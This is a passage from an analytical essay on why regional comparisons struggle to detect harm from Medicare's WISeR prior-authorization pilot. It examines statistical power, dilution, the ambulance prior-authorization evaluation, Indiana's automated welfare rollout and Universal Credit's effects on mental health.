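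Deaths are a poor test for a different reason. If CMS left out the services that patients could not safely wait for, the death rate would barely change even if the pilot caused a lot of pain. If it failed to do so and some refusals were fatal, those deaths would still be unlikely to show up in the regional death rate, because so few members ask for these services.

### How a regional average dilutes harm

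Dilution follows a simple formula. Let s be the share of people in the region whose care the gatekeeper changes, and e the average effect on those people. The effect on everyone else is zero, so

regional effect = s × e + (1 − s) × 0 = s × e.

Suppose 1 in 100 members asks for a covered service in a year, the company refuses 15 percent of them, and a refusal adds one percentage point to a patient's risk of dying that year. The company then refuses 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015 of its members, or 1,500 per million. One percent of them die because of the refusal, which adds 15 deaths per million members.

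Between 4 and 5 percent of people in traditional Medicare die in a normal year. At 4.5 percent, that is 45,000 deaths per million members, and the gatekeeper would add 15. In the six WISeR states, which have 6.4 million members, it would cause 96 extra deaths a year on top of about 288,000.

If there were one extra death per 100 refusals, the actual national rate of use, 3.2 percent of members, would mean 48 extra deaths per million members, or about 300 a year in the pilot states. That assumed death rate is probably far too high, because most of these people were being treated for pain.

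The share s should also include patients whose doctors never asked. If there were as many of these patients as refusals, and the effect on them was the same, the regional effect would double.

### The smallest effect a study can detect

Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all studies would miss it because chance would push their estimates below that line. The probability of finding a real effect of a given size is the study's statistical power. The usual target is 80%, which requires the true effect to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest reliably detectable effect is therefore about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

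Take one year before the pilot and one year after, with 6.4 million members in the pilot states and 26.7 million elsewhere. If deaths varied only because individuals' luck varies, the smallest detectable change in the death rate would be

2.8 × √(0.045 × 0.955 × (2/6,400,000 + 2/26,700,000)) ≈ 0.00036,

or 360 deaths per million. That is 24 times the 15 extra deaths in the example. Following a smaller group, made up of the people most likely to be affected, improves the odds.

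| People whom the study follows | Number in the pilot states | True rise in the death rate | Smallest detectable rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 6.4 million | 0.0015 points | 0.036 points |
| Members who would ask for a covered service | 64,000 | 0.15 points | 0.36 points |
| Members whom the company would refuse | 9,600 | 1 point | 0.93 points |

Limiting the study to the 9,600 refused patients cuts the group to a hundredth of its size. The average effect becomes a hundred times larger, because everyone who was harmed is still in the group, while chance variation grows only tenfold, the square root of a hundred. Such a study could just detect the harm. But researchers would need to know which patients in other states the company would have refused, and no company reviewed those patients.

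These figures make the study look stronger than it is, because they leave out shocks that affect a whole state. A bad flu winter in Texas would change the death rate by much more than 15 per million. Researchers looking for changes in deaths after regional rollouts have had this problem even with policies far larger than WISeR.

### Deaths and the expansion of Medicaid

From 2014, some states opened Medicaid to nearly all adults with low incomes, and others did not. The expansion suited a study of deaths in that it was permanent, allowed comparisons between whole states and gave insurance to millions of people. But it changed the insurance of only about 2 percent of people aged 55 to 64, according to *Simulated Power Analyses for Observational Studies* (Black, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2019), so any effect on deaths among that 2 percent would be heavily diluted in the death rate for the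 whole age group.

To find out how large an effect must be for this design to detect it, Black and colleagues tested the design on made-up policies. Using real death records from 2001 to 2013, before the expansion, they pretended that 22 of 41 states had expanded Medicaid in 2011. They then deleted some of the later deaths in those states at random, as if the policy had prevented them, and checked whether their analysis detected the drop. They repeated this 1,000 times for each effect size, from no deaths prevented to 8 percent, and counted only deaths that medical care can often prevent, such as those from diabetes or heart disease.

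| Analysis | Smallest reduction in deaths found 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences, state data | 2.55% |
| Difference-in-differences, county data | 2.88% |
| With a further comparison to people aged 65 to 74, state data | 2.17% |
| With a further comparison to people aged 65 to 74, county data | 2.33% |

People aged 65 to 74 already had Medicare, so subtracting the change in their death rate removes some of the effect of statewide events.

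Dilution makes these thresholds hard to reach. If only 2 percent of an age group gained insurance, a 2.17 percent fall in the whole group's deaths would require deaths among the newly insured to fall by 2.17 ÷ 2 = 109 percent, which is impossible. This assumes that the newly insured were as likely to die as anyone else their age. If they were 3.8 times as likely, a 30 percent reduction in their deaths would be enough. Surveys may also undercount the people who gained coverage, which would make the threshold easier to reach.

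For the real expansion, Black and colleagues found no significant change in deaths in county data. In state data, after a comparison with people over 65, they found a significant fall of about 1.5 percent. In their simulations, the same analysis detected a true effect of that size only about half the time. Two competent teams could therefore study the same real reduction in deaths, and one could detect it while the other missed it by chance.

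Low power also distorts the significant results, because only unusually large estimates reach significance. When the true effect was under 1 percent, the significant estimates were on average two to five times too large, and for the smallest effects nearly a tenth of them had the wrong sign. A pilot of a gatekeeper that slightly raised deaths could therefore occasionally find a statistically significant reduction in deaths.

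If a similar threshold of 2 percent applied to WISeR, the smallest detectable rise would be 900 deaths per million, or about 5,800 a year in the six states. Only 9,600 people a year receive a refusal in the earlier example, so refusals would have to kill about 60 percent of them before the study could reliably detect the effect. WISeR's threshold will not be exactly 2 percent. Medicare's members die far more often than people aged 55 to 64, which makes the rates steadier, but six pilot states give less information than 22. To detect the deaths in the example, the threshold would have to be about sixty times lower than 2 percent.

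Black and colleagues also tried focusing on groups that gained the most insurance, such as Hispanic adults and people without a high school diploma, which made the analysis less sensitive. The effect was larger in these groups, but they included fewer people and their death rates fluctuated more. Narrowing the group helps only if it removes many unaffected people without removing most of the affected ones. Death certificates record race and education but not income or insurance, so the researchers could not select the people most likely to be affected.

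### Following the people whom a policy affects

Miller and colleagues used answers to a large government survey from 2008 to 2013 to choose about 566,000 people who would be aged 55 to 64 in 2014 and who either had low incomes or had not finished high school. They linked each person to Medicaid enrollment records and to death records up to 2017. In states that expanded Medicaid, the share of these people enrolled during a year rose by 12.8 percentage points relative to other states, and their yearly death rate fell by 0.132 percentage points, or 9.4 percent of the group's average rate of about 1.4 percent.

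The gap in death rates was steady before the expansion, then widened, reaching 0.09 points in the first year and 0.21 points by the fourth. Deaths from disease fell, while deaths from causes such as car accidents did not. People over 65, who gained nothing from the expansion, showed no change.

The researchers also checked for a problem with tests of earlier trends that Roth identified and many studies never consider. They calculated that the steepest steady drift their test would probably have missed could account for 0.089 points of the fourth-year effect of 0.208. The remaining 0.119 points would still support their finding.

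There is still reason to be cautious about the size of the effect. Dividing 0.132 points by the 12.8 percent of people who enrolled gives a fall of about one percentage point in each new member's yearly risk of death. Black and colleagues cite a yearly risk of 2.3 percent for Medicaid members of this age, so insurance would have to prevent more than 40 percent of their deaths. Miller and colleagues argue that people can benefit without enrolling, because a hospital can sign up an eligible patient on the spot and Medicaid can pay earlier bills. About 50 percent of the group became eligible, and dividing by that share instead gives a fall of about a quarter of a percentage point per person, which is more plausible. The right value of s depends on who the policy reaches, which is as uncertain for a gatekeeper as it is for Medicaid.

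Critics of these findings prefer the Oregon Medicaid lottery because the state chose the winners at random. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Letter to the Editor* calls the lottery the "best word" so far and stresses that it found no improvement in deaths or physical health. According to Miller and colleagues, though, the lottery's estimate was a 16 percent reduction in deaths over 16 months, with a margin of error too wide to rule out a large change in either direction. Random assignment removes the problem of parallel trends but does not make up for a sample that is too small. Citing the lottery as evidence that Medicaid saves no lives repeats the mistake of treating an undetected effect as zero.

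A much larger experiment did find an effect. The US tax agency sent letters about health insurance to 3.9 million randomly selected households that had paid a penalty for being uninsured. Black and colleagues report that the death rate among those aged 45 to 64 fell by 0.06 percentage points, from about 1 percent. Whether Medicaid reduces deaths is still debated. The Mercatus Center commentary *If Medicaid Expansion Saves Lives, We Still Don't Know How* ranks the study by Miller and colleagues among the best on the subject, but also points to newer evidence that casts doubt on earlier findings of fewer deaths. But the two studies that most clearly found an effect both followed large numbers of individuals whose insurance was likely to change because of the policy.

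Even random assignment and individual health records may not be enough to show how prior authorization affects health. Brot and colleagues had both, but their estimates were compatible with either serious damage to patients' health or a significant improvement. The approval requirement applied to roughly 4 percent of prescriptions. They measured each patient's exposure as the share of the patient's drugs from the year before that the new plan restricted.

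WISeR has no random assignment, but its evaluators can use Medicare claims to identify and follow everyone who received one of the pilot's services in 2024, about 207,500 people in the six states and 850,000 elsewhere. This group would leave out people who first needed such care in 2026, but it would contain far fewer unaffected people than the whole membership.

A study of this group could detect some harms short of death. Suppose that a quarter of these people normally visit an emergency room in a year, that the pilot refuses or delays treatment for 15 percent of the group, and that 1 in 20 of those affected makes a visit they would not otherwise have made. The share with a visit would rise by 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 percentage points. Ignoring statewide shocks, the smallest detectable rise would be about 0.4 points, so the study would probably find the harm. If the same refusals and delays raised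 the risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point, the death rate would rise by 0.015 points. The smallest detectable rise would be about 0.2 points, so the study would probably miss the increase in deaths.

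## A finding of no harm, examined: Medicare's ambulance pilot

The ambulance pilot that CMS cited in support of WISeR covered repetitive, scheduled, non-emergent ambulance transport (RSNAT). Nurses, rather than software, reviewed the requests. CMS's claim that the pilot had no adverse effect on care matches the findings of Mathematica, the company now evaluating WISeR. Mathematica published its methods and results in enough detail for outsiders to check the claim.

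### The rides and the approval rule

Most of the rides took people with kidney failure to and from dialysis, which cleans the blood and usually takes three to four hours, three times a week. Medicare pays for an ambulance only if the patient can't safely travel any other way, but for years it did little to enforce this rule. Between 2003 and 2017 it paid $7.7 billion for 37.5 million scheduled rides to and from dialysis, and many of the patients did not qualify (Eliason, League and colleagues, *Ambulance Taxis*, 2025). Prosecutors accused some companies of paying patients to ride.

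CMS introduced prior authorization in December 2014 in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina, where members took about six times as many of these rides as members in states that never joined the pilot. CMS added Delaware, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia, West Virginia and Washington, DC in January 2016, as Congress required. The rule resembled WISeR's. An ambulance company could request authorization in advance, or carry the patient and face a review before Medicare paid.

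Reviewers refused 65 percent of requests in 2015, according to Eliason and colleagues, and the rate fell to 44 percent over the next three years. Some requests lacked documents, and others were for patients who did not qualify. About half of the ambulance companies that Mathematica surveyed said a first answer usually took six to ten business days. Companies could carry patients while they waited, but some carried fewer.

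### The comparison and its results

Asher, Contreary and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Medicare Prior Authorization Model*, compared the eight pilot states and Washington, DC, with 13 other states: Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Indiana, Kentucky, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Montana, Nebraska, Ohio, Tennessee, Texas and Washington State. They picked the 13 to resemble the pilot states in the number of rides members took, the growth in that number, the number of ambulance companies and the number of members in rural areas. They matched on 2013 figures in case companies had changed their behavior in 2014 in anticipation of the pilot.

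Very few Medicare members take scheduled ambulance rides, so the evaluators studied only people with kidney failure or severe bedsores, who made up over 85 percent of riders. They followed these people from 2012 through 2019 and counted each person once per quarter, which gave 13.2 million observations. They used the standard regression, which estimates the pilot's effect as a single number, and adjusted for age, sex, race, health and a few other characteristics.

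Use of the rides fell by 72 percent and spending on them fell by about as much, which saved $746 million over five years. The table shows the results for care and health.

| Share of people in a quarter with | Before, in pilot states | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled ambulance ride | 4.1% | −3.0 points |
| An emergency department visit | 35.9% | −0.9 points |
| An unplanned hospital admission | 26.3% | −1.0 points |
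| Death | 5.45% | −0.01 points |
| *Kidney patients only:* | | |
| Any scheduled dialysis | 54.3% | −0.8 points |
| Emergency dialysis | 2.3% | +0.5 points |
| Admission for complications of kidney failure | 1.9% | −0.3 points |

(Only about half of the kidney patients had scheduled dialysis in a given quarter, presumably because some of them did not yet need it.)

The only clear warning sign is a rise of about 20 percent in emergency dialysis, the outcome one would expect to change first if patients were missing their usual sessions. The evaluators called the changes in dialysis small, noted that admissions for complications had fallen, and concluded that the pilot did not appear to have reduced the quality of care or access to it.

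### Reports from patients and clinics

The evaluators also surveyed ambulance companies, doctors, and staff at dialysis clinics and nursing homes, whose answers were much less reassuring. In the second-wave states, 64 percent said patients had delayed or canceled treatment because of a refusal. Around three-quarters in both waves said the rule was causing patients and their families emotional distress. Some patients learned just before an appointment that Medicare would not cover the ride, and had to cancel or find another way there.

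Patients turned to relatives, taxis, buses and ride-sharing services, and some drove themselves in hazardous conditions. Those who paid for ride-sharing or county transport reported costs of $2 to $20 per round trip. At three sessions a week, that is about $300 to $3,100 a year, none of which appears in Medicare's records.

Like the Washington hospital survey of WISeR, this survey has no comparison group, and the ambulance companies had lost business because of the pilot. The question about delays asked only whether any patients had been affected, so a clinic with one missed appointment could say yes. But 59 percent of respondents agreed that the pilot had successfully reduced unnecessary rides, and most of the ambulance companies agreed that fraud had been a serious problem, so respondents were not hostile to the pilot in general.

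The interviews with patients probably err in the other direction, toward understating harm. In the first-wave states, the evaluators met patients at dialysis clinics, with the help of clinic staff, so they were unlikely to meet anyone who had stopped coming to dialysis.

Asher and colleagues suggest that these accounts may come from a small number of especially disadvantaged patients. That may well be right, but it would also explain why the regional averages did not show the harm.

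### Signs that the comparison was off

The evaluators struggled to find comparison states for the first three pilot states, because almost no other state used these rides as heavily. According to the appendices by Asher and colleagues, Georgia, Indiana and Tennessee, the states matched to the first wave, had about 2,570 rides per 100,000 members, compared with 3,390 in the pilot states. About 38 percent of their members lived in rural areas, compared with 17 percent in the pilot states. The evaluators then weighted individual patients so that the two groups had similar shares of rural, older and Black patients. Weighting can adjust for differences in the mix of patients, but not for differences in hospitals, state policies or local events.

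The two waves can be used to check how well the comparison worked. The first wave lost far more rides than the second, so if lost rides caused the other changes, those changes should usually be larger in the first wave.

| Estimated effect, in percentage points | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled ambulance ride | −4.8 | −1.3 |
| Emergency ambulance trip | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| Unplanned hospital admission | −0.7 | −1.4 |
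| Any scheduled dialysis (kidney patients) | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Emergency dialysis (kidney patients) | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Death | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Instead, most of the changes are larger in the second wave. The fall in scheduled dialysis in that wave is especially hard to believe. The loss of rides was probably somewhat larger among kidney patients than the 1.3 points for the whole group, but most of those who lost rides would still have had to go a full quarter without any scheduled dialysis. Few people who depend on dialysis would survive that, and deaths did not rise. Something other than the pilot must have changed the dialysis figures in these states or in the comparison states.

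This weakens the best statistical evidence that the pilot did harm. If lost rides caused the extra emergency dialysis, the first wave should have had more of it, unless far more of its rides had been unnecessary. Emergency dialysis was also less common in the pilot states to begin with (2.3 percent, against 3.2 percent in the comparison states), so part of the increase could be that gap closing for unrelated reasons. I would not dismiss the evidence, since staff described the same problem, but it is far from proof.

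The same doubts apply to the reassuring results. The evaluators did not believe that the pilot had reduced emergency visits and admissions. They attributed these declines to chance, to underlying differences between the states, or to policy changes such as a new payment rule for long-term care hospitals that affected some comparison states. The decline in admissions for complications of kidney failure could have the same causes, so it is not good evidence that patients were unharmed.

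The estimated fall in emergency visits was 0.94 points, with a standard error of 0.06. That is almost 16 standard errors from zero, so chance, at least as the evaluators measured it, can't explain the fall. Either the pilot reduced emergency visits, or the comparison was wrong by far more than the stated margin allows. A similar error for deaths, in proportion to how common they are, would be about 0.14 points a quarter, nearly three times the largest rise in deaths within the evaluation's margin.

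### Error margins and the regression

The margins of error are too narrow, partly because the evaluators clustered by person although CMS applied the rule to whole states. The pilot provides only nine state-level before-and-after changes to compare with 13 others, and its first wave provides only three.

Staggered start dates can bias the standard regression, but the bias is probably small here. The evaluators also compared each wave separately with the 13 states that never joined, which avoids this bias, and the estimated effect on deaths was within about 0.03 points of zero both times. In an earlier round of the evaluation, they found no sign that effects grew or faded over time.

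A less obvious problem is how the evaluators adjusted for health. They used a score based on each patient's diagnoses in the same calendar year, including those made after the pilot began. If a patient missed dialysis because of a refusal and developed heart failure, the patient's score would rise, and the regression would treat a later death as partly the result of poor health rather than of the pilot. A score from before the pilot would have avoided this. The published results don't show how much difference the choice of score made.

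### How large a harm the study could have missed

Even if the comparison and the margins were perfect, the result for deaths would not rule out substantial harm to the people who lost their rides. The evaluators did not calculate how much harm was possible, but their figures allow a rough estimate.

The estimated effect on deaths was −0.01 points a quarter, with a standard error of 0.03. The top of the 95 percent range is therefore

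−0.01 + 1.96 × 0.03 ≈ 0.049 points.

This is an average over everyone in the study, and only about 3.0 percent of them lost rides in a typical quarter. Dividing by that share, as the dilution formula requires, gives

0.049 ÷ 0.030 ≈ 1.6 points.

The study could not rule out that losing an ambulance raised a patient's risk of dying by up to 1.6 percentage points every quarter, an increase of about 30 percent over the whole group's average death rate of 5.45 percent.

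A rise of 0.049 percentage points in the quarterly death rate would also add up to about 1,300 extra deaths over five years, on top of roughly 145,000 that would have happened anyway. This estimate uses about 2.65 million person-quarters of data from the pilot states after the start, as implied by the savings figures ($746 million ÷ $281 saved per person per quarter).

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

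- The pilot could affect only the people who lost rides altogether. If it also harmed patients who kept riding but missed sessions while waiting for approval, more people share the same total, and the limit for each is lower.
- The harm showed up in the quarters when people were without rides.
- Without the pilot, death rates would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states.
- The evaluators' standard error is right.

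The 30 percent also depends on how ill the people who lost rides were. Eliason and colleagues found that dialysis patients died at a rate of 3.4 percent a month in months when they took ambulance rides, or about 10 percent a quarter. A rise of 1.6 points is about a sixth of that baseline. But the patients who lost rides were probably healthier than those who kept them, so the right baseline is likely lower than 10 percent.

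The last assumption, about the standard error, is the one I trust least. Suppose each state's death rate in this group drifts by 0.1 points, about a fiftieth of its level, for reasons of its own. With nine pilot and 13 comparison areas, this adds

0.1 × √(1/9 + 1/13) ≈ 0.043 points

of uncertainty, and the combined standard error rises from 0.03 to about 0.053. The largest rise in deaths that the study can't exclude then becomes 0.093 points for the whole group, or about 3 points for those who lost rides. That is more than half of the average death rate.

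None of this is evidence that the pilot caused any deaths. The best estimate is still no change in deaths, and the evaluators' range is as consistent with about 1,800 fewer as with 1,300 more.

### The case for believing the result

The pilot clearly reduced rides. Use dropped by around 70 percent immediately after the start in the first three states, and by a similar proportion a year later in the others. Nothing changed in the comparison states on either date. No plausible difference in trends could produce two such drops, so faults that matter a lot for an effect of 0.05 points on deaths barely matter here.

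The size of the fall is weak evidence about patients' health. The best additional evidence on health comes from Eliason and colleagues, economists who studied the same pilot with their own data on all dialysis patients in Medicare. They compared pilot areas with the rest of the country, clustered standard errors by federal court district rather than by person, and tried several newer methods for staggered start dates. They found that payments for the rides fell by 68 percent, and they found no evidence of harm to patients.

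The most useful analysis covers only people who had taken at least 100 rides before prior authorization began. This removes most of the dilution, because a large share of these patients depended on ambulances.

| Monthly outcome among frequent riders | Average | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis sessions | 11.88 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| Death | 1.15% | −0.04 points | 0.17 points |
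| Any hospital stay | 17.9% | −0.8 points | 0.5 points |

The result for dialysis sessions is strong. At worst, these patients missed an average of about 0.08 sessions a month, or one a year. Even if only a fifth of them lost their rides, those patients would each have missed less than half a session a month. Missing dialysis is the most obvious way that losing an ambulance could kill someone, so this result is better evidence against a large number of deaths than either study's death figures.

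Their estimate for deaths is much less precise. The top of the range is a rise of about 0.28 percentage points a month, one-fourth of these patients' normal death rate. If half of them lost their rides, the upper limit for those who did would be about 1.7 points over three months, close to the 1.6 points that the Mathematica figures cannot rule out. The two studies, which used different data and methods, found no increase in deaths but could not rule out one of about this size.

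The two analyses cover the same states at the same time, so they are not independent experiments, and an unrelated event in Pennsylvania in 2015 could bias both. Clustering by court district is an improvement but still not quite right, because Pennsylvania's three districts all got the rule on the same day.

Eliason and colleagues also show that patients who kept their rides were sicker than earlier riders. Their risk of dying in a given month was 0.7 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 3.5 percent. One would expect this if reviewers mostly refused people who could travel some other way, but it doesn't show that they refused only those people.

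In their 2021 working paper, Eliason, League and colleagues wrote that patients' health outcomes "did not change" and concluded that most of the rides had been unnecessary. The abstract of the published version says more accurately that they found no evidence of an effect, although the conclusion still says that the savings did not come at the expense of patients' health. Unchanged health outcomes also would not rule out other harms. A patient who loses the ambulance can still get to dialysis and stay alive if a daughter takes three mornings a week off work to drive. The ambulance may not have been medically necessary under Medicare's rules, but losing it still put a burden on the family.

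Based on the two studies, I think it's very likely that the pilot stopped a great deal of waste and that most patients who lost rides still got to dialysis. It probably caused few deaths, if any. It almost certainly caused some patients stress, expense and missed appointments, but nobody has measured how many patients were affected. CMS's statement that there was no adverse effect is stronger than the evidence supports. Mathematica was more careful, recommending continued monitoring and warning that the pilot might still affect individual patients.

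### From ambulance rides to back injections

The ambulance results are a weak guide to whether WISeR is safe. When Medicare refused to cover a ride, the patient could still have the treatment, and often had a relative or a taxi to get there. In WISeR, the company refuses to cover the treatment itself. Some patients will have good alternatives, such as physical therapy, but a person who needs a fractured vertebra repaired will not.

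The rides were also unusually easy to cut. CMS started in states with exceptionally high use, in an industry where fraud was common. Asher and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply even to the same rides in states with more moderate use, and they treat the smaller savings in the second wave as the better guide to a national program. WISeR's six states together use its services at about the same rate as the rest of the country. CMS suspects waste in those services too, but there is much less reason to expect that reviewers could cut them by 72 percent without refusing people who need them.

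The ambulance pilot also lacked WISeR's AI software and its payments for refusals, so a good result there can't show that either is safe.

Problems with dialysis are also much easier to detect. Patients go three times a week, Medicare has a bill for nearly every session, and someone who misses several may end up in an emergency room within days. A patient waiting for a steroid injection produces no such record. If Mathematica evaluated WISeR using only the quality measures from its ambulance study (emergency ambulance trips, emergency visits, unplanned admissions and deaths), it would probably find no harm in a case like that of Michael Edgerly, the retired mailman who spent weeks unable to drive or leave the house.

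## Rollouts that did show harm: automated welfare in Indiana and Universal Credit in Britain

Regional comparisons can also find harm. Indiana automated its welfare offices a few counties at a time, and benefit records show that support fell steeply in the counties that switched. Britain introduced a digital benefit called Universal Credit area by area, and household surveys found a rise in psychological distress.

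### How Indiana's system worked

In December 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help run food aid (SNAP), cash aid for poor families with children (TANF), and Medicaid. Governor Mitch Daniels wanted less fraud, lower costs and a system that people could use without visiting an office. The Indiana Daily Student's *Outsourcing plan for Indiana's welfare system begins with state workers' switch* (2007) described a plan in which IBM's group would collect documents and recommend benefits to state workers, who would still make the final decision.

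About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centers. Families had previously had a local caseworker who knew them and guided them through the forms. Under the new system, software put each task in a queue, and callers reached a different operator every time. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the notice sent to the family did not say what the mistake was. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) draws these details from court records and earlier reporting. About 11,000 documents were waiting for processing in December 2007, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 had gone missing. One woman lost Medicaid and then food aid because she missed a phone interview while in the hospital with terminal cancer, although she had called to explain.

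The system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and 20 more that May. The state had left the most populous areas for later, and it halted the expansion in January 2009 before reaching Indianapolis. It canceled the contract that December. By then 59 of the 92 counties, with 48 percent of the state's welfare cases, had switched.

### What the benefit records showed

Wu and Meyer linked monthly records of nearly 3 million recipients of these benefits to tax records, using anonymized identifiers. They compared the 59 automated counties with 31 that never switched, leaving out the two largest counties, which were very different from the rest. The automated counties were poorer and more rural, but food-aid enrollment in the two groups had moved almost in parallel for 18 years, through several recessions.

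| Program | How often people must renew | Fall in enrollment after one year | Gap six years after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash aid (TANF) | Every 6 months | 24% | None |
| Food aid (SNAP) | Every 6 to 12 months | 15% | 3%, not statistically significant |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | 4% | 2% |

A before-and-after comparison would have missed much of the loss of food aid, because the recession was pushing more families to apply. In the counties that switched in 2008, the share of people receiving food aid had fallen by 3 percent or less after six months.

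Comparisons with other states support the result for food aid. Wu and Meyer got similar estimates when they added counties just across Indiana's borders. They also built a synthetic Indiana, mostly from Ohio, Utah, Wisconsin and Kentucky, and at the worst point the real state had about 10 percent fewer food-aid cases than the synthetic one. A 15 percent fall in counties with 48 percent of the cases would lower the state total by only about 7 percent, but both methods point to a large loss.

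The result for Medicaid is less certain. As a placebo test, Wu and Meyer looked at programs that IBM did not handle. Social Security and Medicare enrollment hardly changed in the automated counties. Enrollment in federal disability and old-age support for poor people (SSI) and the number of children getting free or reduced-price school meals both fell by 2 to 3 percent, though only the SSI result was statistically significant. They suggest that people no longer had a caseworker to tell them about these programs. Another possibility is that enrollment in the automated counties was falling relative to the others for unrelated reasons. An unrelated decline of 2 to 3 percent could explain most of the fall in Medicaid enrollment, which averaged 2.8 percent over three years, but not the losses of food and cash aid.

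### Who lost benefits

Some of the people who dropped off the rolls may not have been entitled to benefits. Overpayments of food aid in Indiana fell sharply after 2008 relative to the rest of the country, and reducing them was one of the system's aims. Enrollment figures don't show which of these people needed the help.

Wu and Meyer used tax records to measure each person's income in 2007 or earlier, so losing benefits could hardly have affected the figure. The ambulance evaluators' health score lacked this protection. Wu and Meyer then compared people joining the food-aid program, and separately people leaving it, with the same groups in the other counties.

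| People in automated counties, relative to comparison counties | Earlier income | Disability rate |
|---|---|---|
| Joining food aid | 8.9% lower | 6.7% higher |
| Leaving food aid | 7.9% lower | 5.1% higher |
| Still receiving it | 2.8% lower | 2.5% higher |

The people who still managed to join were poorer than usual, so the new hurdles must have mostly put off better-off applicants. But the existing food aid recipients whom the system pushed out were poorer and more often disabled than those who normally leave. An official who looked only at the people still on the program would have seen aid going to a slightly needier group and might have called the system a success.

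Renewal also explains why enrollment fell more in some programs than in others. The monthly rate of leaving rose by about 1 percentage point for cash aid and 0.7 for food aid, and hardly at all for Medicaid. To check whether cash-aid families were worse at coping with paperwork, Wu and Meyer followed people who had been on all three programs just before the rollout. Over three years, their cash-aid enrollment fell by 11.5 percent, their food-aid enrollment by 4.2 percent and their Medicaid enrollment by 0.02 percent. Because these were the same people dealing with the same call centers, the difference probably came from the programs' rules. Cash-aid recipients had to renew most often and report every change in income, while Medicaid patients could often get help from a hospital or clinic that wanted to be paid.

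### Why the comparison could see the harm

Nearly everyone on food aid had to renew within a year, so the system affected a large share of the people counted. In WISeR, only about 3 percent of members use the services in question. Indiana also recorded the outcome for everyone every month as a by-product of paying benefits, and a third of the counties never switched to the new system.

Even so, the study did not have enough statistical power to detect every loss. The table applies the threshold of 2.8 standard errors to the average effect over three years.

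| Program | Estimated fall | Standard error | Smallest fall reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash aid | 19.0% | 5.3 | 14.9% |
| Food aid | 10.1% | 2.6 | 7.3% |
| Medicaid | 2.8% | 1.5 | 4.3% |

If Indiana had automated only Medicaid, a study like this could easily have found no significant effect, and officials could have announced that the system did no harm.

These standard errors treat each county as a separate test, but the state switched whole groups of neighboring counties at once. When Wu and Meyer clustered by region, they had only six clusters, so they used the wild bootstrap. The losses of food and cash aid over three years were then significant only at the 10 percent level, and the fall in Medicaid was no longer significant. The evidence that Medicaid enrollment stayed lower for years after the state dropped IBM is therefore suggestive at best.

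The different start dates matter much less. All three waves began within seven months, and 82 to 87 percent of the weight in the standard regression came from comparisons with counties that never switched. Newer estimators gave similar losses, usually slightly larger.

### What the Indiana study leaves open

Wu and Meyer did not measure health, and they leave it to later research. County death rates would have been little use. Medicaid covered 13.5 percent of people in the automated counties, so a 4 percent fall in enrollment means that about 0.54 percent of residents went without it. If this raised their yearly risk of dying by a full percentage point, which would be a very large effect, the counties would have had 54 extra deaths per million residents, or about 150 a year. Roughly 9,000 per million die in a normal year, so deaths would have risen by 0.6 percent. In the Medicaid simulations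 by Black and colleagues, even the best analysis needed a change of about 2 percent to detect an effect.

The study also can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of losing caseworkers, because both changes happened at the same time, along with a private contractor, document scanning and less tolerance for mistakes. Wu and Meyer blame the lack of personal help, the rigid treatment of errors, and the delays and technical faults. That is a sensible reading of the court records, but testing it would require counties that got the software but kept their caseworkers.

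Food-aid enrollment started to rebound around July 2009, when IBM agreed to a plan to correct its faults and the remote system was still running. The rebound slowed after the state canceled the contract. This suggests that the backlogs and lost papers did more damage than applying by phone or online, although some families may have just reapplied. According to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Critics*, the state planned to keep the call centers and document imaging that IBM had introduced and combine them with face-to-face help.

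The state stopped the rollout after 15 months because unanswered calls and lost documents had made it clear, without a regional comparison, that something was wrong. The comparison came many years later and was used to study other questions, such as how many people had lost benefits and which ones.

### Universal Credit and psychological distress

Universal Credit replaced six British benefits for people who were out of work or had low incomes. It began in northwest England in April 2013 and was available throughout the country by the end of 2018. People claim online, wait at least five weeks for their first payment and are then paid monthly. Unemployed claimants may have to spend up to 30 hours a week looking for work, and can have their payments cut if they don't.

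*Effects on mental health of a UK welfare reform, Universal Credit* (Wickham, Bentley and colleagues, 2020) uses 197,111 interviews with 52,187 people, taken from a household survey that had followed its participants since 2009. The survey includes 12 questions about matters such as sleep, concentration and confidence, and the researchers counted anyone who scored above 3 out of 12 as distressed. They compared unemployed people with everyone else of working age, except those not working because of a disability, before and after the new benefit reached each person's area. A local shock such as a hospital closure would affect both groups, so much of its effect cancels out.

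About 32 percent of unemployed people were distressed before Universal Credit was introduced. Afterward, that share rose by 6.57 percentage points relative to other people (95 percent confidence interval 1.69 to 11.42). Wickham and colleagues estimate that this meant 63,674 more people in distress by the end of 2018, about a third of whom might meet the threshold for depression. The interval for that total is wide, from about 10,000 to 117,000, partly because the sample had only 1,267 interviews with unemployed people in the year before the change.

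The government replied that the study contained no evidence of a causal link, according to Poverty and Social Exclusion's *Universal Credit, Employment and Mental Health*, which is highly critical of the reply. The objection goes too far, because the researchers designed the study to estimate a causal effect, and the gap in distress between the two groups had been steady until the reform arrived. But Wickham and colleagues acknowledge a real weakness, which is that Britain was also cutting other benefits in these years, including through a cap on total payments and a freeze on rates. If those cuts hit unemployed people harder just as Universal Credit reached them, the estimate is too high. However, about 27 percent of unemployed people were still on the old benefits, which biases the estimate downward.

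Brewer, Dang and Tominey (2024), in *Universal Credit*, used the same survey but defined the affected group more carefully. Claimants in an area with the new benefit usually moved onto it only when their circumstances changed, for example when they lost a job. The economists therefore estimated how much worse unemployment was for a person's mental health under the new system than under the old one. They found no link between when an area introduced the benefit and its population or job market in 2011.

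| Household | Effect on mental health, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.084 worse |
| Lone parents | 0.139 worse |
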